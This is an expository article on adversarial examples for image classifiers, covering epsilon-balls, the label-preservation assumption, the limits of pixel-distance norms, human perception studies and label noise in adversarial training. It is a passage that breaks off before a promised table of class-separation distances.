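# Epsilon-balls and semantic similarity: why small perturbations can change an example's true class

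## What the epsilon-ball is and what it is assumed to contain

An adversarial example is, roughly, an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most research deals with image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list, and most of it lets the attacker move a test image up to a set distance, ε (epsilon). The images within that distance form the epsilon-ball around the original. Researchers score a model's answer on any of these images against the original's label, which is fair only if the alteration hasn't changed the subject of the picture.

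The original label does not always hold throughout the epsilon-ball. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A standard attack program altered a test image labelled "horse", changing each colour value by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. People who looked at the result no longer agreed with "horse". The benchmark keeps the old label anyway, so it marks a model wrong for naming what the picture now looks like. The size of the change is therefore not enough to determine whether the old label still applies.

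### Measuring the change

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), with one number per pixel if the image is grey and three if it is in colour. A CIFAR-10 photograph is a colour image 32 pixels on a side, so its list has 3,072 numbers. A classifier f assigns a class to each list. The true labelling function, O, gives each input its correct class. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) also let O return a "garbage class" for inputs that nobody could label. In practice, people stand in for O. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, warns against treating human labellers as equivalent to O because, although they may be the best approximation available in object recognition, they make mistakes and fall for optical illusions.

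A perturbation Δ is a list of n changes to add to x, and an L^p norm reduces it to a single number:

‖Δ‖ₚ = (|Δ₁|ᵖ + … + |Δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three distance measures in wide use, for images with values between 0 and 1. L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance. L∞ is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. L0 is the number of pixels that change, and a colour pixel counts once even if all three of its values change. L0 is often called a norm, though strictly speaking it isn't one. Changing one greyscale pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 under all three measures. Changing a hundred such pixels gives 100 under L0, 10 under L2, and still 1 under L∞.

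The epsilon-ball around x is the set of all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where the researcher chooses the norm. For photographs, the usual values of ε are those used by *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard. It covers CIFAR-10 and the far larger ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. For MNIST, a set of grey handwritten digits, the usual value is 0.3, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used for both training and testing.

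| Ball | What it permits |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, ε = 8/255 | every colour value may move 8 steps out of 255, about 3% of the range |
| ImageNet, L∞, ε = 4/255 | every colour value may move 4 steps, about 1.6% of the range |
| MNIST, L∞, ε = 0.3 | every pixel may move about 76 steps, so blank background can rise from 0 to 0.3 and full ink fall from 1 to 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, ε = 0.5 | one value may move by half the range, or all 3,072 by a little over 2 steps each |

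The MNIST budget is by far the largest, and it is not far below the upper limit. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any digit into a uniformly grey square, which a classifier could label correctly only by luck.

### Doing without the true label

The broadest definition of an adversarial example, given in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017), covers any input that an attacker has deliberately designed to make a model produce a wrong output. In symbols, f(x′) ≠ O(x′), where f(x′) is the model's output and O(x′) is the correct one. The definition doesn't mention distance or require an original image. Goodfellow includes a phone photograph he took of an apple in a mesh bag after looking for a strange setting, which a state-of-the-art vision model of the time tagged only as "material".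 He would also count failed attempts, since otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition. Researchers have never settled on one of the competing formal definitions.

The broad definition is hard to work with because it needs O(x′). An attack produces a new, unlabelled image for every test example and every model tested, and hiring people to label them all is slow and expensive. So researchers copy the label from the nearest labelled image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed training on such images and openly described replacing the human labeller with a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points".

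The norm-bounded definition builds the copying in. Take a test example x with label y that the model classifies correctly. An input x′ is an adversarial example for x if

f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

A computer can check both conditions with no person in the loop, because O has disappeared from them. It comes back as an assumption, which Tramèr and colleagues state explicitly and most papers leave in the background. This is the label-preservation assumption:

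For every test example (x, y) and every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, O(x′) = y.

The assumption applies to every test image and to every point in its ball. Because the whole dataset shares the same ε, it has to be small enough for the test image closest to another class, even if the other images would allow a larger one. Adding random noise of size ε to a few thousand pictures and finding them all still recognisable would only tell us about typical points in the ball, whereas an attack searches for untypical ones. A grey square in the ball also violates the assumption, since its true label is the garbage class, not y.

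The assumption also applies only to images inside the ball. Any number of images outside it may also deserve the label y. Croce and colleagues accept this and call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient. A ball can therefore be wrong in two independent ways: it can leave out images that belong with x, or it can include images that don't. Only the second breaks the assumption.

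For photographs, the original reason to assume that the true class stays the same throughout the ball came from how images are stored. An ordinary digital image stores each value in 8 bits and discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier should not respond to smaller changes. The assumption is about as safe as it could be in a ball of that size, but a radius of 8/255 is eight times as large, and the storage argument doesn't cover it. Croce and colleagues take their budgets from earlier literature and describe them as "chosen such that the true label should stay the same", which describes their aim and is not evidence that the label does stay the same. MNIST pixels are nearly all "ink" or "no ink", so Goodfellow and colleagues thought it fair to expect a model to cope with perturbations spanning a range of 0.5 (0.25 either way),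 and they reported that people read the resulting digits without difficulty. They observed this only for the perturbed digits they looked at, while the assumption covers every image in the ball.

### Scoring and training over the ball

With the label copied, a model's robust error is

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(x + Δ) ≠ y} ],

where the bracket 1{…} equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, and E averages over examples drawn from the data distribution. A test example counts as an error if even one perturbation in the ball moves the model off y. Robust accuracy is 1 minus this quantity. The y in the formula is always the label of x, never O(x + Δ). Suppose some Δ really does turn a horse into a deer. A model that answers "deer" then adds to the robust error, while a model that goes on answering "horse" does not, although it has just committed what the literature calls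 an invariance-based error.

Adversarial training tries to push this error down during learning. Because the 0-or-1 score gives an optimiser nothing to follow, Mądry and colleagues replace it with a smooth loss L and choose the model's parameters θ to solve

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + Δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is an attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever the attack turns up. For the attack they use projected gradient descent, PGD for short. It starts at a random point in the ball and repeats the step

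xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

For each value in the image, the gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction that increases the loss. PGD moves every value by α in that direction, and the projection Π then moves any value outside the ball back to the edge. The model learns to label whatever image results as y. Training on CIFAR-10 used 7 steps of size 2 inside a ball of radius 8, all on the 0-to-255 scale.

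Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain how such small changes can affect a model's output. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the average weight has magnitude m, moving all n values by ε in the direction of their weights' signs increases the sum by εmn. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, the increase is about 96m, even though each value moves by only about 3% of its range.

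Finding the exact worst perturbation is computationally intractable in general, even for networks with a single layer, so published robust accuracy figures are bounds. RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as the most widely used standardized benchmark in the field, computes its scores with a program called AutoAttack. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. Two are variants of PGD with different losses, one searches for the smallest perturbation leading to a chosen wrong class, and one works without access to the gradient. An attack can miss an error that exists, so the resulting robust accuracy is an upper bound.

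Certified robustness gives a lower bound on a model's actual robustness. A certification method proves that f gives the same answer at every point of a particular ball, so no attack within that ball can change that answer. This bound is often well below the actual robustness, particularly if the model wasn't trained with certification in mind. The proof concerns only f, not O, so it holds even if the ball contains an image with a different true class, such as deer.

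### Close, indistinguishable, of the same class

Researchers have given different accounts of what the ball is for. Carlini and Wagner treat the norms as reasonable approximations of perceived distance, though they grant that no metric perfectly measures similarity as humans perceive it. Mądry and colleagues want the permitted perturbations to capture perceptual similarity. Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that perturbations ought to be imperceptible. He would make ε as large as it can be without changing the true class, to test the model on as much of the input space as possible. The robust-error formula supports his view, since it assumes only that the neighbours of x share its class.

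These accounts conflate three relations between two images: being numerically close, being indistinguishable to a person, and belonging to the same class. All three hold in the best-known adversarial example, where a tiny perturbation makes a model classify a panda as a gibbon. Goodfellow explains in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the change is so small that it disappears when the image is saved as an 8-bit file for publication. A person can't see the difference and would label both images a panda. The example is a little misleading, because two images can easily satisfy some of these relations without satisfying the others.

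An image can be inside the epsilon-ball and still look visibly different from the original. In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) perturbed a photograph of an ox under an L∞ limit until a classifier labeled it a traffic light. The image still showed an ox, but the smooth sky behind the animal was visibly mottled. When they used an L0 limit, which restricts the number of pixels changed, the changes were hidden in the grass.

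An invisible change can also be large under some norms. Carlini and Wagner fooled an ImageNet classifier by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which the eye cannot detect. That is the smallest change the file format allows under L∞, but it can be the largest possible under L0, which counts altered pixels.

Two images can share a class without being indistinguishable or having the same content. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match and trying to get past an automatic copyright filter. He can crop the video or film a television screen. Every pixel may change, and viewers can easily see that the video has been altered, but it still shows the same fight. Gilmer and colleagues call this a content-preserving perturbation and distinguish it from one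 that viewers can't detect. Belonging to the same class requires even less similarity, since any two images of cats share a class.

The horse from CIFAR-10 shows the failure that matters most for the assumption. The perturbed image is within the permitted distance, but the people who looked at it judged that it no longer belonged to the same class.

Two images that nobody can tell apart usually have the same true label, but not always. A photograph of a horse can be faded into a photograph of a deer of the same size in 255 equal steps. No pixel value changes by more than 1/255 per step, so no single step is visible. O returns "horse" for the first image and "deer" for the last, so if it returns a definite answer for every image in between, its answer must change across at least one of these invisible steps. Letting O return the garbage class for the ambiguous images in the middle doesn't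 help, because the change from "horse" to garbage would also happen across an invisible step.

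## Why pixel distance misorders images by similarity

An epsilon-ball contains every image within a chosen distance of the image x at its centre. Whatever the radius, it can contain all the images in x's class and no others only if each of them is closer to x than any image of another class. Pixel distance is far from ordering images this way, because it can place images that look alike far apart and images of different things close together. Tramèr and colleagues call such a distance misaligned with the true labelling function.

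### A brighter picture and a missing bird

Take a colour photograph 224 pixels on a side, which has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values between 0 and 1. It shows a bird about 30 pixels across. Brighten the whole picture by adding 0.1 to every value (assume that none was above 0.9). The L2 distance between the two versions is

0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 38.8.

Now go back to the original and paste a 30 × 30 picture of a piece of fruit over the bird. This affects 2,700 values. If the root-mean-square change is 0.4 per value, which is a fairly strong contrast, the distance is

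0.4 × √2,700 ≈ 20.8.

In pixel distance, the picture with no bird is a little over half as far from the original as the brighter picture of the same bird.

The squared L2 distance is the number of changed values times their mean-square change, so a faint change over a large area can produce a larger distance than a drastic change over a small one. The bird fills 1.8% of the picture, so uniformly brightening the picture by more than about 0.054, or 14 steps out of 255, produces a larger L2 distance than replacing the bird with the fruit. The gap is even wider under L0, because the replacement changes 900 pixels while the brightening changes all 50,176.

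Norms also don't depend on where the changes fall. Suppose the same 900 pixel changes were scattered at random over the photograph instead of grouped in a square, and every value stayed in the 0-to-1 range. All the norms would be unchanged, but the picture would show the original bird behind a light speckle, because the changes would no longer form a piece of fruit.

Tramèr and colleagues edited ImageNet photographs to replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, at an L2 distance of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry, at 22. They also added random noise of the same L2 norm to each original, and they describe the result as imperceptible. On a 224-pixel image, noise of that size would move a typical value by 12 to 14 steps out of 255, so a careful viewer might see some grain, but the image still shows a goldfinch. Any L2 ball around the original goldfinch photograph that contains the noisy version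 also contains the pineapple version. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same problem in any dataset with small objects, because covering one up takes only a small L2 change.

They conclude that making a classifier robust at a fixed L2 radius must leave it either too sensitive to the noise or unresponsive to the fruit. That is slightly too strong, because a classifier could happen to get both images right. But training over the ball can't target this outcome, because if the radius is large enough to cover the noise, the model is also trained to label the pineapple a goldfinch.

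*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) proves a result that holds for any division of all possible n × n images into classes, including one made by a person. At most one class can contain more than half of all images. In every other class, changing on the order of n of the n² pixels is enough to move nearly any member out of the class. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the paper's formula gives 634 of the 150,528 values as enough for 99% of the members.

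The theorem is weaker evidence about photographs than it seems, because it counts every possible grid of pixel values equally. Almost all such grids are static, and even the ones a person could label are presumably mostly faint shapes in static, which a small change can easily erase. Dai and Gifford give a more convincing example when they point out that line drawings are small perturbations that carry meaning. A one-pixel-wide line across a 224-by-224 image covers 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the total, and a few such lines on a blank background can make a face.

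### Does L∞ do better?

L∞ orders the bird images correctly. Brightening the picture has an L∞ norm of 0.1, while the pasted fruit must change at least one value by 0.4 or more. Goodfellow favoured L∞ on similar grounds, arguing that some norms are better than others for copying labels to nearby images. He searched MNIST for the closest pairs of different digits, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. The closest pair under L1, which adds up the absolute changes, was a 7 and a 9 that differed in 91 pixels and had an L2 distance of 3.21. Noise that moves all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3 usually leaves it readable, but puts it at an L2 distance of 8.4 from the clean digit. Under L0, L1 and L2, the noisy copy is therefore farther away than a different digit would be. Under L∞, the noisy copy is at 0.3, while the different digit is at 0.996.

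Goodfellow added that uniform noise is the worst case for the other norms, and that L0 and L1 can work better in other cases. A sharp edge is one example. Suppose a black wall meets a white sky along a vertical line running the full height of the 224-pixel picture, and the camera moves so that the line shifts one pixel towards the wall. Hardly anyone would notice, but 224 pixels change from black to white, so the L∞ distance is 1, the maximum. A texture that changes every value by 16 out of 255 has an L∞ norm of only 0.063, yet people may well see it.

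| Change to a 224 × 224 colour image | What a viewer sees | L0 (pixels) | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.1 to every value | the same bird, brighter | 50,176 | 38.8 | 0.1 |
| Paste fruit over the bird | no bird | 900 | 20.8 | at least 0.4 |
| Shift a black-and-white edge by one pixel | almost nothing | 224 | 25.9 | 1 |
| Add a texture of 16 steps everywhere | a faint pattern over the picture | 50,176 | 24.3 | 0.063 |

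Under each of the three norms, some change that leaves the bird alone is at least as large as the one that removes it.

The effect of a texture also depends on its pattern, which L∞ doesn't measure. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) took the kind of computed patterns that film and game studios use for marble, wood and cloud, and added them to 5,000 ImageNet photographs with an L∞ limit of 16 steps out of 255. Inception v3, a common classifier at the time, had an error rate of 22.3% on ordinary photographs. The rate rose to about 27% with random noise that moved every value by the full 16 steps, 57.7% with a typical Perlin noise pattern, and 73.2% with the most damaging Perlin pattern. The random noise had the largest L2 norm that the limit allows, so the Perlin patterns caused far more errors without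 being larger under any norm.

These are errors by a model, and the patterns' effect on the true class is less clear. Co and colleagues open with a photograph of a tabby cat that a classifier labels "shower curtain" after they add the noise. Tramèr and colleagues cite this as a perturbation of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a shower-curtain print, while random noise of the same size has no meaning. But the new label came from the classifier, which gave "shower curtain" a probability of 0.236, less than the 0.279 it gave "tabby" and "tiger cat" together. A person might well still see a cat, perhaps behind a patterned curtain. Co and colleagues make the more modest point that the L∞ limit is a proxy for keeping the true class the same. They also observe that coarse patterns appear more visible than fine ones at equal norm.

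### What people saw at equal distances

Testing whether equal distances look equal requires asking people. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) did this in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, running three online studies, one for each norm, with 399 participants in the United States. Each participant chose the best label for each of 25 small images from a list of ten.

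In each study, one group saw ordinary test images. A second saw attacked versions that fooled a classifier but that the researchers had tried to keep looking like the originals. A third saw versions at the same or a similar distance from the originals, made to mislead both people and the classifier. Each participant saw only one kind, so nobody could compare an image with its original. Sharif and colleagues reasoned that if separate groups disagree about what two images show, the images can't be perceptually similar. Agreement only makes similarity likely.

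For the L0 study, a member of the team edited MNIST digits by hand in a photo editor while watching the classifier's response. For the other two, a program altered CIFAR-10 photographs using SSIM, a structural similarity score that agrees fairly well with human judgements of image quality. The program optimized for high SSIM in the images meant to look the same and low SSIM in the misleading ones, with the same distance limit for both. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original label.

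| Norm and images | Size of change | Ordinary images | Attacked, meant to look the same | Attacked, meant to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4 to 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The digits are the clearest case. The misleading edits changed 4.48% of the pixels on average, about 35 out of 784, and the harmless ones changed 4.90%, so the misleading digits were wrongly ranked as more similar to the originals under L0. When Sharif and colleagues took a majority vote on each of the 75 misleading digits, none kept its original label. Participants were nearly as confident as they were with ordinary digits, at 4.19 against 4.47 on a five-point scale, so they evidently saw the edited images as other digits.

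The photographs are weaker evidence that any image changed class. Participants' confidence fell to about 3 on the misleading versions, and they had to choose one of the ten labels even if none seemed right, so some of the wrong answers were probably guesses at an unclear picture. The original label was no longer obvious, but the picture may not have shown something else.

The limits were also large compared with those in today's benchmarks. An L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the RobustBench limit for CIFAR-10, and an L∞ distance of 0.1 is more than three times the benchmark's L∞ limit of 8/255. Sharif and colleagues chose the L2 limit by experiment because they had found no published estimate of the largest change that people fail to notice. At the L∞ limit of 0.1, participants' accuracy fell by 12 percentage points even on the images meant to look the same. Sharif and colleagues accept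 that people might not be fooled at lower limits. They also say that the adversarial examples in earlier papers may well have been imperceptible, since an attack doesn't have to produce the most misleading image that its limit allows. They claim that the limits themselves permit, in principle, images that no longer look like the original.

### Turning and shifting a picture

Sharif and colleagues had shown that two images within the distances commonly used at the time may not look alike. They argue that images can also look alike without being within those distances, using rotated and shifted photographs from *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017). Two of these, a dog and a horse from CIFAR-10, still look like the same dog and horse, even though at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each image had changed. The L2 distance was at least 15.83,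 more than two and a half times the distance at which people's accuracy fell to 57% on the misleading photographs. The L∞ distance was at least 0.87 out of a possible 1.

The distances are so large because a norm compares each position in one image with the same position in the other. After a shift, the tip of the horse's ear lines up with a piece of sky, and nearly every other part is mismatched too.

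Engstrom and colleagues rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to roughly a tenth of their width, limits chosen to keep the pictures visually similar. Many of these changes are noticeable, but they don't change the image's class. For each test image, the researchers tried 775 combinations of angle and shift and counted the model as wrong if it misclassified any of the results. The accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 93% to 3%, and that of an ImageNet classifier from 76% to 31%. Because shifting an image can push part of it out of the frame, they repeated the test with a black border wide enough to keep everything in view. The CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy still fell to 7%.

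Adversarial training inside an L∞ ball did little to protect models against rotations and shifts. A CIFAR-10 model trained this way had only 6% accuracy under these transformations. On MNIST, the adversarially trained model did worse than the ordinary one, with 1% accuracy compared with 26%. These were models from the late 2010s, and Engstrom and colleagues fixed much of the weakness by training on rotated and shifted images and taking a vote over several random transformations of each input, which raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 82%. But robustness scores measured inside the ball did not reveal the weakness, so someone first had to think of testing rotations.

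Replacing the norm with a score closer to human vision doesn't necessarily fix the order. Sharif and colleagues found a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.89, where 1 means identical, between pictures of two different animals, but only 0.77 between one of those pictures and a noisy copy of itself. The rotated horse scored 0.36 against its original. Researchers later tried to solve the same problem with distances learned from human judgements.

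### How often the nearest image shows something else

Researchers picked or built the examples so far. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a rough idea of how well pixel distance predicts class across a whole dataset. It finds the training image closest to each test image and copies its label, which is the epsilon-ball's labelling rule without the distance limit. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, measured how often the copied label was right. STL-10, in the last row, is another ten-class photograph dataset, with larger images than CIFAR-10.

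| Dataset | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 82% | 96% | 97% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 27% | 40% | 35% | 18% |
| STL-10 | 29% | 32% | 28% | 11% |

For roughly 65% of CIFAR-10 test images, the closest training image under L2 belongs to another class. Under L∞ the figure is 82%, and random guessing would be wrong about 90% of the time. Two CIFAR-10 images of the same class can be as much as 51.7 apart in L2, which is close to the 55.4 between an all-black image and an all-white one. The closest test and training images from different classes are only 2.8 apart.

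MNIST scores well under L1 and L2, probably because its digits are centred, similar in size and drawn on a blank background. Even there, L∞ has the lowest score of the four, although it did best in Goodfellow's noise comparison. One person's digit nearly always has full ink at some pixel where another person's is blank, so the L∞ distance between them is close to 1 whether or not they wrote the same number.

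Park and colleagues compared separate photographs, though, and the epsilon-ball was not designed to match different photographs of the same kind of object. A larger training set would also supply closer neighbours, and probably better labels. The results are strong evidence against pixel distance as a general measure of similarity, but it may still work very close to an image. No CIFAR-10 training photograph lies within the usual ball around a test photograph from a different class. The smallest L2 distance between classes is 2.8, more than five times the usual budget of 0.5, and the smallest L∞ distance is 0.22, seven times the usual 8/255.

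### Very small distances

One could defend the norms by arguing that their ordering of distant images doesn't matter if every image very close to x looks like x. Engstrom and colleagues, who study rotations, accept that two images are visually similar when they are close enough in some norm, and deny only that visually similar images must be close. If the limit on L2 or L∞ distance is small enough, no pixel value can change by more than the eye can detect, and the pattern of the changes makes no difference.

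The argument is sound for those two norms, except for the rare image so close to a class boundary that an invisible change moves it across. The most dramatic examples are also outside the usual limits. On a 224-pixel image, a perturbation within the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 has an L2 norm of at most 6.1, while the one that turned a goldfinch into a pineapple has a norm of 19. L0 is different because it limits only how many pixels change, so even a one-pixel change can turn a black pixel white.

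Still, the reply supports a guarantee in only one direction: images that are close enough look alike, but images farther apart may or may not. The ball therefore leaves out most images that look the same. Brightening an ImageNet photograph by 5/255 puts it outside the 4/255 ball, and so does moving a sharp edge by one pixel. The distances between photographs in a dataset can't show that the ball is small enough either, because an attack can create new images. The horse image that people no longer recognised in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues was not in any dataset, but it was inside the usual ball because the attack had changed each colour value by at most 8/255.

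Sharif and colleagues warn that shrinking the ball enough to stop images from misleading people may also prevent researchers' attacks from finding adversarial examples.

A norm can't determine the radius within which every image keeps the original's true class. Someone has to look at the images to find that radius, and it may differ from one original to the next. At the same contrast, pasting fruit over a bird 30 pixels across takes an L2 change of 20.8, but for a bird 10 pixels across it takes only 6.9.

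## What a fixed radius does near the true class boundary

The bird pictures showed that the largest safe radius depends on the original image. Tramèr and colleagues give this radius a symbol. For an input x with true class y, the distance to the true boundary is

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is a class other than y },

that is, the size of the smallest perturbation that turns x into an example of something else. The garbage class doesn't count. Turning a horse into a deer counts towards ε*(x), but smearing it into a blur that nobody could label doesn't, so even a ball smaller than ε*(x) may contain unlabelable images. The boundary in question belongs to O. A model has a boundary of its own, where f changes its answer, and the two rarely coincide.

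### A worked example

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂) and its true class is the sign of x₁. The point (0.3, 0) is positive, and the nearest negative inputs lie just across the line x₁ = 0, so ε* is 0.3 under both L2 and L∞.

In two dimensions, an L∞ ball is a square. With a radius of 0.2, the square around (0.3, 0) runs from 0.1 to 0.5 in the first coordinate, so every point in it is positive and the label-preservation assumption holds. But the square excludes (0.3, 5), which is also positive because it differs only in the second coordinate, which doesn't affect the class. A model that predicts the sign of x₁ − 0.1x₂ is right everywhere in the square, where the expression never falls below 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.08, so it would be certified as robust there. Yet the model misclassifies (0.3, 5), where the expression is −0.2.

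With a radius of 0.4, the square runs from −0.1 to 0.7. The strip between −0.1 and 0 is negative and takes up 0.1 of the 0.8 width, or 12.5% of the area. A model that gives the true class of every input is now scored as wrong on this example, because an attacker can choose a point in the strip, where the scoring rule accepts only "positive". A model with its boundary at −0.15 passes, although it mislabels every input between −0.15 and 0.

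The goldfinch pictures by Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the same tradeoff. A small ball leaves out harmless changes, while a large one rewards a model for invariance-based errors, in which its prediction stays the same even though the true class has changed.

Someone who checked the larger square by adding random noise would land in the strip one time in eight and soon notice the problem. In an L2 ball, this check stops working as the number of dimensions grows. A disc of radius 0.4 around (0.3, 0) has about 7% of its area across the line. If each input had 3,070 more coordinates that didn't affect its class, giving it as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, that share would fall below one part in 10⁵⁰⁰. Adding random noise would almost never produce a negative input, but an attacker could produce one by subtracting 0.31 from the first coordinate.

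### One radius for many examples

A benchmark applies the same radius to every test example. Suppose the true boundary is at x₁ = 0 and the examples' first coordinates are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Each example's distance to the boundary is |x₁|, so at ε = 0.4 the ball crosses the boundary for 40% of the examples. At ε = 0.01 it still crosses for 1% of them, while for an example at x₁ = 0.9 the radius is only a ninetieth of the distance to the boundary. No radius above zero is safe for the whole dataset, so some researchers have proposed a separate radius for each example.

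At ε = 0.4, even the true labelling function would have a robust accuracy of only 60%, and no model can do better. Each positive example between 0 and 0.8 can be paired with the negative example exactly 0.8 to its left, and their balls meet at the midpoint. A model gives the midpoint a single label, so it must fail on at least one of the two examples. These pairs make up 80% of the data, so at least 40% of the examples count as errors.

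Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, give a general method for finding the fewest errors any model can make when each image can be perturbed by up to ε. They take equal numbers of images from two classes and mark every pair of differently labelled images that are at most 2ε apart. Then they find the largest set of marked pairs in which no image appears twice. Any model makes at least one error on each pair in this set, and some model makes no more errors than that.

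Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to 2,000 training images each of the MNIST digits 3 and 7, and to the classes with the same numbers in CIFAR-10 and in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Under L∞, the classes were so well separated that the bound was uninformative. Under L2, as the radius grew, the unavoidable error rose and adversarially trained models fell further behind the optimum. Training stopped converging beyond a radius of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. They suspect that attacks this large move much of the data close to the boundary.

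At an L∞ radius of 0.5, every ball contains the uniformly grey square that Mądry and colleagues described. A model gives the grey square one label, so it can be robust only on images of that class, which make up 10% of a balanced ten-class dataset. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, uses this limit to catch faulty attacks. Anyone who reports better accuracy than random guessing at 0.5 has made a mistake. For L2 on MNIST, the guide uses the distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label. The median distance is below 9, so a claim of robustness at a radius above 9 isn't believable.

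Both checks rule out absurdly large radii, but they can't tell us how much smaller the radius must be before the labels hold.

### Points that cross become mislabelled training data

Adversarial training keeps the original label even when an attack crosses the true boundary, so it can introduce wrong labels, known as label noise, into the training data. In the two-coordinate example with a radius of 0.4, an attack on (0.3, 0) can produce (−0.1, 0), which the model then learns to classify as positive. If the data also contain a genuine example at (−0.1, 0), the model receives the same input with two opposite labels.

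Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that this label noise can arise even when no image clearly crosses the boundary. They treat the true label as a probability distribution, so an outright crossing is the extreme case of a shift in that distribution. For example, a slightly unclear picture might be a cat with probability 0.95 and a dog with probability 0.05. If an attack makes it more ambiguous, the probabilities might become 0.85 and 0.15, but training still uses the clean picture's label.

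The effect adds up across the training set because the attack alters every image. If the clean labels were certain and each attacked image still belonged to its original class with probability 0.9, about 10% of the labels copied from the clean images would be wrong, even though no image had changed much.

Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the share of wrong labels, p, that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

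p ≥ (ε/2)(1 − q)(σₘ/L) − (ε²/4)σ_M − √(log(2/δ) / 2N)

q is the average probability of the recorded label on clean images, and N is the number of images. L limits how quickly the probability of the original label can change, and σₘ and σ_M are the smallest and largest curvature of that probability inside the ball. At small radii, the bound rises with ε and is higher when the clean images are more ambiguous.

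The theorem requires σₘ to be positive, so the probability of the original label must curve upwards in every direction. This is hard to satisfy for an image that everybody labels the same way, because that probability is already close to its maximum of 1. If q equals 1, the bound is uninformative, even though a perfectly clear example such as (0.3, 0) can still cross a sharp boundary. The theorem therefore describes ambiguous images better than it describes perturbations that cross a class boundary.

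Dong and colleagues also looked for a symptom of label noise. Adversarially trained models show robust overfitting, in which their error on attacked test images starts to rise again after a certain amount of training. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images once and trained a new network on the fixed results in the ordinary way. At a radius of 16/255, the network overfitted markedly. Networks trained on the clean images or on images with Gaussian noise did not, even when the noise had a radius of 80/255, so the size of the perturbation can't fully explain the overfitting.

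In their adversarial training runs, overfitting diminished when they reduced the radius or kept only the images that a group of other models classified most confidently. Both results fit the theorem. *Soften to Defend* (2024) also reports less overfitting with smaller attacks, and none with very large random noise. Softened labels, which give some probability to other classes, narrowed the gap between training and test performance. Dong and colleagues had likewise reduced overfitting by using a trained model's predicted probabilities as labels.

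This evidence is indirect, because no one in these experiments was asked what the attacked images showed. An attack adds patterns that models associate with the wrong class, and those patterns might cause overfitting whether or not a person can see them. Softened labels can also help a model for reasons unrelated to wrong labels. But the basic mechanism doesn't depend on these experiments. If ε exceeds ε*(x), the copied label is wrong somewhere in the ball, and the attack searches the ball for inputs where the model's prediction differs from that label.

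### How far apart the classes are

This would matter little if real images were far from the true boundary. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) presents the best-known evidence that they are. Adversarially trained models usually lose accuracy on ordinary images, and some researchers had concluded that the loss was inevitable, perhaps because different classes lie very close together. Yang and colleagues checked whether they do by finding, for each image, the nearest training image with a different label in L∞ distance.

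The table gives the smallest distance found in each of four datasets. SVHN contains photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broader ones. The last column shows the results with randomly assigned labels.

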